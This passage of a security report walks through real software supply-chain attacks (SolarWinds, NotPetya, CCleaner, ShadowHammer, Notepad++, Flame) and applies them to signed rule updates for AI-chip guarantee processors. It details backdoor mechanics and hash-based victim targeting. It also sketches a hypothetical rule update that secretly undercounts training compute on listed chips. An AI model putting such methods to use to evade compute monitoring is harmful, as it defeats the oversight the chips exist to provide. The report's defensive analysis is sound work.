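The directive also told agencies not to reinstall Orion from any forthcoming patch until CISA gave further guidance. Vendors normally fix bad software with an update, but SolarWinds' own updates had carried the malicious code. SolarWinds had a fix ready within three days of learning of the attack. By the end of December, the National Security Agency had examined a fixed version and confirmed that it removed the known malicious code. SolarWinds also said that it would re-sign its products with new certificates.

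In guidance of 6 January 2021, CISA warned that even the fixed version of Orion might carry some risk, because the attackers had had long and secret access to the build process and probably knew Orion's code well. They were therefore well placed to find ordinary flaws that would remain after SUNBURST was removed.

By 15 December, Microsoft had taken control of the domain that the SUNBURST backdoor used for its lookups, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. Some replies to those lookups made SUNBURST switch itself off permanently, so whoever controlled the domain could disable copies that were still looking it up. This did not keep out intruders who already had passwords or other backdoors. Each of the nine compromised agencies had to clean its networks and then get an independent review to check that the attackers were gone. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior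 Administration Officials* (2021), most had finished by 12 March, three months after the discovery.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) found that federal agencies had often been slow to share information with one another, and that some had kept too few records for investigators to reconstruct what had happened on their networks.

### How SolarWinds changed its build system

Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became chief executive of SolarWinds in January 2021, told a Senate committee the following month that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate". *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021) describes the company's plan to build its software in several independent systems and check that each compiled release matched the source code.

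By that spring, SolarWinds was compiling its software in three separate environments with different login credentials and comparing the results. If an attacker tampered with the program in one environment, it wouldn't match the other two. The company later made the environments temporary as well, and MSSP Alert's *SolarWinds Evolves Software Development Model With Security in Mind* describes them as destroying themselves after completing a task.

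Both changes seem well suited to countering SUNSPOT, which relied on a build server that stayed in place for months and on nobody having a second build to compare. To repeat the operation, an attacker would have to alter all three builds in the same way and break into each new environment as the company created it.

The design still has gaps. If an attacker changed the source code in the repository, or inserted a malicious component that every build uses, all three environments would produce the same malicious software and the results would agree. Comparing builds also works only if honest builds of the same source come out the same, which takes more effort than it might seem. (Reproducible builds, which are designed to meet this condition, and public logs of signed releases come up again in a later section.) The comparison also takes place inside SolarWinds, so customers have to trust the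 company to do it properly.

### The same attack on a rule update

FlexHEG's k-of-n approval wouldn't prevent a similar attack if the approvers all signed the output of one build server. Suppose version 13 of the rules needs signatures from any five of seven approvers. All seven might read the source code carefully, but if a program like SUNSPOT were on the server, they could still sign a version compiled from code that none of them had read, and the chips would accept it.

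Some customers escaped SUNBURST through luck or habit, in ways that might not protect the owners of AI chips. Organisations that didn't update Orion between March and June 2020 never received the backdoor. Owners of AI chips would largely lose that option under operating licences, which stop them from putting off an update for long. Cutting Orion off from the internet protected other customers, because SUNBURST needed instructions from outside. That might not protect AI chips, because a changed rule could take effect without outside instructions.

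Recovery would also be awkward. Federal agencies could switch off Orion and still have working networks, though they would know less about what was happening on them. A chip can't run without its guarantee processor, so an order to switch off that processor would take the chip out of service. The repair would then have to arrive through the same channel as the malicious update, when owners had good reason to distrust that channel.

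Firmware for a small, simple processor should be easier to examine than a product as large as Orion. But someone has to examine the compiled version, because that is what the chip will run. Each approver could compile the source on their own system and sign only if the result matched the proposed update bit for bit. An attacker would then have to compromise the build systems of five organisations.

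## How did an accounting program's updates spread NotPetya?

On 27 June 2017, attackers sent a destructive program called NotPetya to computers running M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting package, through a backdoor that M.E.Doc's updates had installed. NotPetya then spread by itself through the victims' networks, destroying data at more than 2,000 Ukrainian companies and many others abroad. Three years later, a different group gained similar access through SolarWinds and could have disrupted thousands of networks, but mostly chose to spy.

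M.E.Doc was a good target because companies used it to deal with the tax authorities. Fortune's *Police Seize Servers of Ukrainian Software Firm Suspected of Malware Attack* (2017) calls it the country's most popular accounting software. *The MeDoc Connection*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, says that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it, along with multinationals operating there. Its maker, Intellect Service, was a small company that could send updates to most of the country's businesses.

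### Three altered updates

ESET examined all the M.E.Doc updates released in 2017 and found the backdoor in at least three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers put it in a single module, a 5-megabyte file that also contained a lot of legitimate code. Timestamps in the files suggest that the attackers compiled each altered copy on the day of the release or the day before.

The updates in between, four from 24 April to 10 May and seven from 17 May to 21 June, were clean. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code. But the attackers probably didn't leave the backdoor in the company's main copy of the source, because later builds would then have included it. The altered files may have come from somewhere else. Talos found from the update server's logs that on 22 June the server was passing customers' requests to another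 machine, as it did again during the attack five days later. Talos had no logs for April or May but assumed the same had happened then.

One of the clean updates seems to have limited an earlier attack. On 18 May the attackers used the backdoor to send out ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to restore them, but it infected few computers. ESET's hypothesis is that the attackers did not expect M.E.Doc's update of 17 May. Installing that update removed the backdoor, and most customers had done so by the next day.

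### A backdoor inside the update check

M.E.Doc regularly asked its maker's server whether a new version was available. The attackers added their code to the function that did this, and from the analyses by ESET and Talos it worked roughly as follows:

1. It looked through M.E.Doc's data for EDRPOU numbers, the official numbers that identify organisations doing business in Ukraine, for tax among other things. One copy of M.E.Doc could hold several, since an accountant might work for several organisations.
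2. It collected email and proxy settings, including user names and passwords.
3. Every two minutes, unless told to wait longer, it contacted M.E.Doc's real update server. It put the EDRPOU numbers in the request's cookies, which are short pieces of text that a program can attach to a web request.
4. It decrypted the reply and carried out any commands it contained.

The commands could copy files from the computer, report on its settings, or save a new program and run it. The attackers knew from the EDRPOU numbers which organisation each infected computer belonged to, so they could treat organisations differently.

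SUNBURST had to contact a domain that its operators controlled. Investigators could eventually look for connections to that domain, and Microsoft seized it. The M.E.Doc backdoor contacted only the vendor, so a company watching its network would have seen its accounting software making its usual daily check for updates.

The owners of M.E.Doc denied that their updates had spread the malware. Doctor Web, a Russian antivirus company, tested the module independently and found the same backdoor (*M.E.Doc backdoor lets cybercriminals access computers*, 2017). It concluded that unknown criminals had infected the module. A customer's antivirus log also showed M.E.Doc launching a second file-encrypting program on 27 June, so the attackers sent more than NotPetya that day.

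### From spying to sabotage in a quarter of an hour

Cisco sent two specialists to Ukraine on 29 June, and M.E.Doc gave them its logs and code. They found a web shell on the company's website, a script that lets an intruder run commands on a server through ordinary web requests. The file was dated 31 May. They also found that someone had stolen an administrator's password. The logs for 27 June, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), show what the intruder did with it:

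- **08:57** The intruder logs in to the update server.
- **08:59** After one failed attempt, the intruder gains full control of it.
- **09:09** The web server rejects a faulty change to its settings.
- **09:11** The first signs of redirected traffic appear. The update server is now passing customers' requests to a rented machine elsewhere.
- **12:31** The last redirected request appears in the logs.
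- **12:33** The intruder restores the original settings.
- **19:46** Someone wipes the rented machine.

Talos saw no newly infected organisations before 09:11 or after 12:31. The infected copies of M.E.Doc checked for commands about every two minutes, and one available command matches the way NotPetya first started on victims' computers. The attackers therefore didn't need to send another update that day. They had finished the slow preparation by 22 June, and setting up the attack through the backdoor took about 14 minutes, including time lost to a typing mistake.

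Until then, the backdoor had been useful for spying. It had been on some computers since April, collecting passwords and identifying the computers' owners. ESET described it as a platform for both spying and sabotage, since a command that installs a better spying tool can also install a program that wipes the disk. Defenders who had found it in early June might reasonably have taken it for an intelligence operation, and they could not have learned the attackers' plans from the code.

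By attacking so openly, the group gave up its access to most Ukrainian businesses. This worried Talos, which judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were unlikely to give up such valuable access unless they already had similar access to their most important targets or could easily get it.

A malicious update to AI chips could also lie dormant until its authors wanted to use it. The approvers might take days to agree on a repair, and an operating licence might last three months, so neither would be much help against an attack that took minutes to begin. (What an attacker might do to the chips themselves by remote command is the subject of a later section.)

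### Did anyone sign the updates?

A Ukrainian official told Reuters that nobody had significantly patched M.E.Doc's update server since 2013 (Loeb, 2017). The server ran an old version of ProFTPD, a file-transfer program, with known flaws, and step-by-step instructions for exploiting them were available online. The head of Ukraine's cyberpolice said the company had ignored repeated warnings and that those responsible would face criminal charges (SC Media, *Ukrainian police seize M.E. Docs servers as part of NotPetya investigation*). The company denied that its security was poor.

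The server's old software may not have mattered. Nichols, a researcher quoted in The Verge Today's *Petya medoc vulnerability ransomware cyberattack*, found the file-transfer flaw by scanning the server from outside and thought almost anyone could have broken in, but didn't try it for fear of committing a crime. Talos' evidence suggests the attackers used a stolen password, which would have worked even on a fully patched server.

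Accounts also conflict on whether M.E.Doc signed its updates. *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread*, a news report from July 2017, states that the update system used neither signed programs nor HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic. CNCF's *NotPetya*, a short entry in an industry group's catalogue of attacks, says that the attackers seem to have obtained the signing keys for updates. The news report is probably more reliable because it is more specific and dates from the weeks after the attack.

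If the updates really were unsigned, customers' computers could not tell a genuine update from a forged one, and anyone who controlled the distribution server could send out a forged update. With signing, the attackers would have needed to obtain the signing key or tamper with the build as well. They might have managed it, since Talos found that they had access to much of the company's network. A signature check would also have had to block the update of 22 June or an earlier one, because by 27 June the backdoor was already running and could accept programs that bypassed any check on updates.

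FlexHEG chips would check signatures, so an intruder who controlled only the distribution server couldn't install new rules on them. A later section describes update systems designed to limit what a captured server can do. But the approvers could mistakenly sign a rule update containing a similar backdoor, and the chip would then accept whatever the backdoor's operators sent, even without further signatures.

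### How NotPetya moved through a network

The M.E.Doc update gave the attackers access to the first computer in each network. Once running, NotPetya automatically tried to copy itself to every other machine it could reach, whether or not that machine had M.E.Doc. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) separates these two steps.

NotPetya could spread from one computer to others on its network in several ways. *Nyetya Malware & MeDoc Connection* (Rascagnères and Maynor, 2017) lists two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and two ordinary Windows administration tools. The exploits worked only on computers that lacked a Microsoft patch released months earlier. The administration tools needed no flaw, because they are made to let someone with the right password run programs on other computers. A single unpatched computer, or one with an administrator's password on it, could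 therefore endanger well-maintained computers on the same network.

Customers who installed M.E.Doc's updates promptly got the backdoor, while those who were slow to install Windows updates were vulnerable to the exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* points out that automatic updating, normally a protection, helped the malware reach thousands of companies quickly.

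On each machine, NotPetya encrypted files and overwrote the master boot record, the part of the disk a computer reads first when it starts. It then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the attackers hadn't designed the encryption to be reversible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore considered it more accurate to call the attack destructive than ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*.

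### Why the damage went far beyond Ukraine

Ukraine's cyberpolice confirmed that the attack affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine. It knocked out cash machines, petrol stations and bank branches there, and The Independent's *Russian military to blame for NotPetya cyber attack, says UK Foreign Office* reports that it affected 65 countries. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates that it cost up to $10 billion worldwide.

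The shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck are probably the best-known corporate victims. American prosecutors later named two others, TNT Express, a delivery company owned by FedEx, and Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. These two and a large American drug maker that the prosecutors didn't name lost nearly $1 billion in total, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. Heritage Valley's two hospitals and dozens of clinics lost access to patient histories and laboratory records. Systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology were down for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month.

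NotPetya spread through connected networks to organisations that had no need of Ukrainian tax software, such as a hospital in Pennsylvania. Multinationals with offices in Kyiv needed the software, and those offices were usually on the same internal network as the rest of the company. NotPetya could cross from the Ukrainian branch to headquarters, and from there to any other connected network. Early in the outbreak, Talos saw infections at organisations with no obvious link to Ukraine, but it concluded that every installation had originally come through M.E.Doc's updates. It advised companies to put M.E.Doc and their Ukrainian systems on a separate network and monitor the links to the rest of the business.

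It is less clear whether the attackers meant to hurt foreign companies. Talos thought the targets were Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business with it. The British assessment, published in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), attributes the wider damage to NotPetya's indiscriminate design. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, which fits the British view better if the attackers were working for Russia.

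Several governments have blamed Russia for NotPetya. Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, and the next day Australia joined Britain and the United States in condemning Russia (Taylor, 2018, *Australian Government attribution of the 'NotPetya' cyber incident to Russia*). The Kremlin "categorically denies the allegations", The Washington Times (2018) reported. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. No court has tested those charges.

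### The second alarm

Radio Farda reported that, according to Ukraine's interior minister, M.E.Doc's servers began sending out and activating a virus again at 1:40 p.m. on 4 July, a week after the attack. The minister said police stopped it before 3 p.m., an hour or more before its expected peak. The cyberpolice then seized the servers. Associated Press' *Ukrainian police seize software company's servers* is vaguer, saying that a police spokeswoman hinted that another M.E.Doc update had gone out or was about to. Talos doesn't mention a second wave in its analysis, although its colleagues had been working with M.E.Doc's maker since 29 June.

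The seizure left most Ukrainian companies without a working supplier for their tax-filing software, and the government extended the tax deadline by a month. After a hijack, approvers of chip rules might also have to extend a deadline so that chips don't lock down while the update channel is closed. The majority extension that Aarne and Petrie propose would help, as long as the current version isn't the malicious one.

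### The same failure in November 2026

Vendors still lose control of their distribution servers. The most recent large case involves cPGuard, a security program made by OPSSHIELD for the Linux servers that host websites. Zorz (2026) reports in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that the attacker began on 1 November by opening a customer account under a false name. The attacker then installed a free trial to study how the program communicated with OPSSHIELD's licensing system. An hour and a half later, the attacker started sending specially crafted requests to the billing website, and within minutes could run commands on the billing and licensing server.

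Shortly after 02:00 UTC on 2 November, the attacker uploaded eight fake versions of cPGuard to the company's update storage. Customers' servers installed them between 02:08 and 03:20, according to the revised timeline in *Обновление cPGuard за 72 минуты поставило бэкдор почти на 3000 Linux-серверов* (Antipov, 2026). About 2,950 servers ran the malicious script with full administrator rights. The script copied password hashes, access keys and records of typed commands, and left a hidden way for the attacker to return.

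The script sent what it collected to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker could fetch it through a compromised account. As with M.E.Doc, a customer would have seen only traffic to the vendor. By late on 2 November, OPSSHIELD knew of 32 files that the attacker had retrieved, each stolen from a different customer's server, according to The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026). The company expected that this early count might change.

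The attacker used a stolen key to the update storage, which is different from a signing key. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) doesn't say whether cPGuard checked signatures. If it did, the attacker must also have been able to produce valid signatures. OPSSHIELD used the same channel to send out a new version that removed the backdoor, and told customers to replace any password or key the script might have copied.

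The operation took about ten hours from the first probe to the fake update. OPSSHIELD attributed this speed to attackers' use of AI tools to find weak points and read unfamiliar code, though it offered no direct evidence that this attacker had used them.

OPSSHIELD detected the attack within 12 hours, far less than the nine months that infected versions of Orion were in circulation. That would still have been too slow to stop sabotage. NotPetya's attackers finished infecting new organisations in three hours and twenty minutes, and the cPGuard script had enough access to erase the servers it ran on.

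## How did the CCleaner and ASUS attackers reach a few targets through millions of updates?

NotPetya damaged nearly every computer it could reach. Seven weeks after it struck, other attackers began sending a backdoor to about 2.27 million computers through CCleaner, a program that clears unwanted files off Windows PCs, and then pursued only 40 of them. The same group was probably behind a malicious update sent to hundreds of thousands of ASUS computers in 2018. That update contained lists of about 600 computers to target. Attacks like these are harder to notice than NotPetya because almost no one who installs the update is harmed.

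### Five months inside Piriform

CCleaner's maker, Piriform, claimed more than 2 billion downloads by November 2016 and 5 million new users a week. At 5 a.m. on 11 March 2017, an intruder logged in to a Piriform developer's unattended PC through TeamViewer, a remote-control program. Avast, the antivirus company that bought Piriform four months after the break-in, concluded in *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation* (2018) that the intruder must have known the password, because the login worked the first time. Avast guessed that the developer had reused the password on another service, which had leaked it.

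The intruder lacked administrator rights and twice failed to install malicious files, then succeeded with a script. The next night, the intruder moved to a second unattended computer. On 12 April, the attackers installed ShadowPad, a kit for controlling hacked computers, on four Piriform machines, including a build server. They had compiled this copy eight days earlier, apparently for this attack. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) describes how ShadowPad recorded what Piriform's staff typed, including in their programming software. The attackers used passwords it captured to get into more computers.

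Avast completed its purchase of Piriform on 18 July, and the first malicious build of CCleaner appeared on 2 August. Avast drew the lesson that a buyer should examine a company's security as well as its finances.

Piriform released the malicious version, CCleaner 5.33, on 15 August with a valid signature. Cisco Talos (2017) thought it likely that someone had compromised part of the development or build environment, possibly an insider. The malicious code was in the 32-bit version of the program and ran each time CCleaner started:

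1. It waited just over ten minutes, probably to outlast automated systems that run a suspicious program briefly and watch what it does.
2. It stopped if the user wasn't an administrator.
3. It collected the computer's name, network domain, installed software and running programs, and sent them in encrypted form to the attackers' server. The request carried the web address of another Piriform product, so it looked like something CCleaner might well send.
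4. If the server replied with more code, it ran that code in memory.

Meanwhile CCleaner worked as usual. When Cisco Talos published its analysis, one antivirus product out of 64 detected the file.

### How the server chose 40 computers

The CCleaner attackers selected their targets on their server, after infected computers had contacted it. Cisco Talos obtained a copy of the server's files and found a script that checked each computer against separate lists of network domains, internet addresses and machine names. If a computer matched, the server sent it the second stage of the malware. The attackers edited the lists over time, and one version included the domains of Cisco and other large technology companies.

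Of the 1,646,536 computers that contacted the server, 40 received the second stage, or about one in 41,000, according to Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident*. Investigators at first counted 20 victims, because the server's database covered only about four days. The older records had been in a database that crashed on 10 September, probably because the disk was full. But the attackers had copied them to another server, which Avast reached with the help of American law enforcement. The records still have a gap of about 40 hours, so there may have been a few more victims.

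Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecommunications company, had 13 of the 40 computers, according to Security Boulevard's *40 Enterprise Computers Infected with Second-Stage CCleaner Malware* (2017). The Japanese firm NEC had ten, Samsung had five, and ASUS, Sony and Fujitsu had two each. HackRead's *CCleaner Malware* also lists one computer each at Intel, VMware and Singtel, among others.

Chunghwa and NEC were missing from the target list when investigators obtained the server. Avast thinks the attackers removed them once the second stage had arrived. Judging from the logs, the attackers seem to have chosen some of their targets only after seeing whose computers were reporting. They showed interest in internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, which could have given them a way into more networks. Government computers around the world and computers on networks with "bank"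 in their names had also reported to the server, and the attackers could have targeted any of these by adding a line to the list.

It isn't clear what the attackers got from the 40. The second stage installed another backdoor, which could fetch further programs. Avast believes the attackers planned to install ShadowPad next, but found no evidence that they did so on any customer's computer. Cisco Talos advised affected customers to restore their machines from backups, because installing a clean version of CCleaner would not remove anything else the attackers had installed.

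Avast moved Piriform's build system onto its own infrastructure and replaced all the hardware. After another break-in at Avast in 2019, its security chief, Jaya Baloo, told Dark Reading (2019) that staff had checked whether signing keys had been stolen and rechecked six months of releases. They found no sign that the intruders had taken keys or tampered with releases.

### A target list inside the update

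The two infected computers at ASUS may have led to the next attack, which the security firm Kaspersky named ShadowHammer. Kaspersky's Costin Raiu raised this possibility in a Motherboard article that HUP's *Hijacked ASUS Software Updates* reposts. Kaspersky believes the CCleaner group was behind ShadowHammer.

The ShadowHammer attack ran from June to November 2018 through ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers and updates their drivers, applications and start-up firmware. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that the malicious files were on ASUS's official update servers.

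At SolarWinds and Piriform, attackers put malicious code into new releases, while the ShadowHammer attackers modified a finished ASUS updater from March 2015. They overwrote part of its contents with their own program, changed a small piece of code so that this program would run, and kept the file the same size. These changes broke the original signature, so they had to sign the file again, which they did with two genuine ASUS certificates.

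Kaspersky couldn't establish how the attackers signed their malicious updates with ASUS certificates. The genuine ASUS updaters it examined carried a stricter class of certificate, which comes with hardware requirements, and Kaspersky believes the attackers had no access to the signing device. They probably either copied two less well-protected certificates and their keys, or used a machine at ASUS that had them installed. The stricter certificate gave customers little protection, because their computers evidently accepted the other two as well.

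The malicious program identified its targets by their MAC addresses. A MAC address is a 48-bit number that identifies a network adapter, such as the part of a laptop that connects to Wi-Fi. The program computed a fingerprint of each adapter's address with a hash function called MD5 and looked for it in a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded a second-stage program from the attackers' server and ran it. Otherwise it wrote a small file containing a date one week ahead and did nothing else that a user might notice.

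The hashing stopped anyone from reading the targets' addresses directly from the file, but it was weak protection. The first half of a MAC address normally identifies the manufacturer, so each manufacturer's code leaves 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible addresses. An ordinary computer can try them all quickly, and Kaspersky recovered every address on the lists it had.

By then it had 230 different samples of the malicious program, which contained 14 different lists between them. The shortest list had eight entries and the longest 307, and together they covered more than 600 addresses. Some of these weren't unique to one computer. For example, all users of one version of VMware's software have the same address on a virtual adapter. In such cases, the attackers also required a match with the address of the computer's real network card.

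The attackers had to know about individual computers before they could write these lists. Kaspersky never found out where the addresses came from or who the final victims were. CCleaner might be one source, because its backdoor had reported the MAC addresses of 1.6 million computers, but nobody has shown a connection.

The total number of infected computers is uncertain too. More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed the malicious updater, and Kaspersky thought the worldwide total might be over a million. CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, puts the total at around 500,000. eWeek reported that Symantec found at least 13,000 infected computers. The counts of 57,000 and 13,000 don't conflict, because security firms mostly see their own customers' machines.

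ASUS's own entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), lists only computers that met the "specific targeting conditions" as affected. This seems too narrow, because the other computers were also running a backdoored program and the attackers kept sending out new versions with different target lists.

A few users noticed odd updates. In June 2018, one posted on Reddit a screenshot of an ASUS "critical update" with no name or version number. In September, another reported a similar update with a release date of March 2015, and an ASUS account suggested a virus scan. Someone in the June discussion had uploaded a file to a public scanning service, but it was apparently the genuine Live Update program, not the update that program had downloaded.

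### Why ASUS's certificates were hard to revoke

On 31 January 2019, Kaspersky told ASUS about the attack. The usual remedy for a stolen signing key is to revoke its certificate. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in certificates, describes industry rules from 2016 that require certificate authorities to investigate promptly when they learn that someone has signed malware with a certificate, and to revoke it.

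However, ASUS had used the same two certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, including a popular tool for adjusting graphics cards. If the authority revoked the certificates, customers' computers might reject those files too. Kaspersky acknowledged this difficulty but still thought it was necessary to revoke them. A month after its warning, Kaspersky found that ASUS was signing newly released software with one of the compromised certificates.

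Independent timestamps can make revocation less disruptive, but only if the vendor timestamped its files and someone knows when the theft happened. The ShadowHammer files had no timestamps, perhaps because the attackers wanted to hide when they had signed them. A signature without a timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, which is probably why the attackers needed a second certificate when the first expired on 1 August 2018.

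Revocation can be fast when nobody else depends on the certificate. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) examined 857 revoked certificates that had signed Mac malware. The median time from issue to revocation was one day. A certificate that Apple revokes that soon is unlikely to have signed much software that customers need. But the average was 161 days, and a tenth of the certificates lasted about 576 days or longer.

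Vendors can also stop using a compromised certificate, although this doesn't protect anyone from malware signed with it. Zepetto, a South Korean game company hit in a related attack, seems to have stopped using its certificate at the end of February 2019, but the certificate still hadn't been revoked in early April.

The problem should be smaller for a guarantee processor, which runs one set of firmware. If the approvers removed a stolen key from their list, they would have to re-sign only the current version, whereas ASUS had thousands of files. That advantage would shrink if the approvers also used the same keys to sign operating licences, or the approved AI models that a baseline ruleset might allow.

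### An update sent only to the targets

CCleaner and ASUS customers received malicious code whether or not the attackers were interested in them. In 2025, the group that hijacked the updater of Notepad++, a text editor popular with programmers, sent malicious updates only to selected users, while others continued to receive genuine ones.

The developer of Notepad++ disclosed the attack on 2 February 2026 in a statement that CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces. To find updates, Notepad++ asked a page on the project's website where to download the latest version. The attackers had broken into the hosting company's server and redirected some users' requests to their own server, which replied with the address of a malicious installer. The updater ran the installer without adequately checking where it came from.

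Hostinger, the hosting company, found that the attackers had searched its server specifically for the Notepad++ domain, and saw no sign that they had targeted its other customers. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, when scheduled maintenance updated its system software. But they still had credentials for an internal service, which they could have used to redirect traffic until 2 December. Outside investigators thought the attack had stopped on 10 November. Taking both accounts into consideration, the developer estimated that the compromise lasted from June until 2 December.

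Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identifies about a dozen targeted machines among Kaspersky users. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT provider in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. The attackers changed their methods about once a month, so a defender who could recognise the July attack could easily have missed the October one. The security firm Rapid7 attributes the hijack to the Chinese state-sponsored group Lotus Blossom, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*.

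Since version 8.8.9, released in December 2025, the updater has verified the installer's signature and certificate. The developer also began signing the website's replies. Proper signature checks would probably have stopped this attack, because the intruders controlled only distribution. An attacker who also had the signing key could still send a malicious update to a dozen people and the genuine one to everyone else.

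### Why other people's tests don't help

Many companies wait a week or two before installing an update, in case someone else finds a problem. Waiting makes sense for ordinary bugs, which tend to show up on many machines, but it works badly against a selective attack because most other customers will have nothing to report.

Suppose *N* computers install an update, the attackers choose *K* of them, and a tester watches *m* computers picked at random. The chance that the tester sees at least one receive the second stage is about

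1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*m*

For CCleaner, *N* was about 2.27 million and *K* was 40. A tester watching 1,000 computers would have had a less than 2% chance of including at least one of the 40, and a 50% chance would have required about 39,000 computers. A real test laboratory would probably do worse, because its computers aren't on the corporate networks that the attackers were looking for. With ShadowHammer, the chance was zero unless the tester owned a listed computer.

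Reading an update's code reveals more about this kind of attack than watching it run. Every copy of the malicious CCleaner release contained the first stage, and Cisco Talos found it when a new detection tool it was testing with customers flagged the installer. The security firm Morphisec found it independently. Every ShadowHammer sample contained a list of targets, so Kaspersky could work out which computers the attackers wanted without access to any of them. In both attacks, though, the second stage was on the attackers' server, so analysing the update could not reveal what that stage would do.

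Most Notepad++ users received genuine copies, so reading the code in them would not have revealed the attack. Someone would have had to compare the files that different users received. Public logs that force everyone to see the same update, covered in a later section, do this systematically. Logs alone would not have exposed ShadowHammer's lists, because someone would still have had to read the logged file and recognise what the lists were for.

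### One rule update, two sets of rules

AI chips can have much more reliable identifiers than MAC addresses. The location checks described earlier depend on each chip signing its replies with its own secret key. An authority that licensed chips individually would also need a record of who owned each one, and a thief who stole that record could use it to choose targets.

Some update systems treat devices differently for good reasons. Uptane, an update system for cars covered in a later section, gives each vehicle its own instructions. But a malicious rule update could likewise apply one rule to a particular owner's chips and another to everyone else's.

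For example, version 13 of the rules could count a training run's operations correctly on most chips but undercount them on chips in a stored list. Every chip would install the same file, with the same fingerprint and five signatures, and would truthfully attest to running version 13. If an approver tested the update on a thousand of its own chips, none of them on the list, all the counts would be correct.

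This kind of targeting could work even on chips with no internet connection. The CCleaner backdoor relied on a server to select its victims, but ShadowHammer identified its targets without contacting one and went online only to download the second stage.

Unlike CCleaner's and ASUS's customers, reviewers could read the source code. A long list of chip identities would look odd in the firmware of a processor as simple as flexHEG's, but code that reads the chip's own identity would not look odd, because attestation requires reading it.

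Attackers could easily leave an approver's spare test chips off their list of targets, so it would also be better for the approver to test each update on some of the chips its data centres actually use. This should reveal an update that restricts the approver's own chips too tightly. It is less useful against undercounting on someone else's chips, because the owner of those chips may be the only one able to notice and would have little reason to complain.

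## Can an attacker defeat the signature check itself?

The ASUS attackers used valid certificates, so customers' computers correctly verified that the signatures were made with ASUS's keys. The makers of Flame had no such key from Microsoft, so they forged a certificate, and Windows installed their program as a Microsoft update.

Flame was a spying program that researchers discovered in May 2012. Fillinger and Stevens report in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that it infected carefully chosen targets, mostly in Iran, and could record keystrokes, Skype conversations and sound from the microphone. Unnamed officials told The Washington Post that the United States and Israel had built it together. Its use of Windows Update alarmed people far from the Middle East, because about 900 million computers got their updates from Microsoft. Mikko (2012)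 wrote in *Microsoft Update and The Nightmare Scenario*, a post from the security company F-Secure, that antivirus researchers had long feared malware that could imitate that system.

### Two files with one fingerprint

A signature covers a file's fingerprint, so if two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but with a sound hash function nobody can find one. Trying files at random would take about 2^(*b*/2) attempts for a fingerprint of *b* bits. That is 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256, which is infeasible, and 2⁶⁴ for the older MD5, whose fingerprints have 128 bits.

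MD5 also has flaws that make collisions much easier to find. Researchers produced the first ones in 2004, but the two files had to be identical except for a short stretch of random-looking data, which limited the harm. In 2007, Marc Stevens and colleagues removed this limit with a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks any two beginnings, *P* and *P′*, and computes two short blocks, *C* and *C′*, such that

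*H*(*P* ‖ *C* ‖ *S*) = *H*(*P′* ‖ *C′* ‖ *S*)

for every shared ending *S*, where ‖ means that one piece follows the other. If *P* begins a harmless document and *P′* a harmful one, the attacker can get somebody to sign the first and then copy the signature to the second. The attacker needs some control over what the signer signs, since even with MD5 nobody has a practical way to match a file that somebody else has already written.

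In 2008, Stevens, Alexander Sotirov and others used this method to create a false certificate authority that every browser trusted. In response, Microsoft and others banned certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures, starting on 15 January 2009. But CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, pointed out that Microsoft had overlooked one of its own services.

### How a licence became a code-signing certificate

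Terminal Server was a Microsoft product that let many employees use Windows on one shared machine. A company that bought it had to activate a licence server, and Microsoft's system automatically sent back a certificate. Reavey (2012), in *Microsoft releases Security Advisory 2718704*, acknowledged that this system still used an old algorithm, MD5, and issued certificates that could be used to sign code as if Microsoft had written it.

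The certificates were meant only for licensing, but nothing in them ruled out other uses, and they chained up to a Microsoft root that Windows trusted. On versions of Windows before Vista, any customer with a licence certificate could therefore sign programs as Microsoft, without needing a collision. Vista and later versions happened to reject these signatures because the certificates contained a field called "Microsoft Hydra" that was marked critical, and those versions reject any certificate with a critical field they don't recognise.

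The attackers needed a certificate without that field. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) and Sotirov's *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* describe roughly how they got one:

1. They predicted the whole content of a licence certificate that Microsoft would issue, including its serial number and dates.
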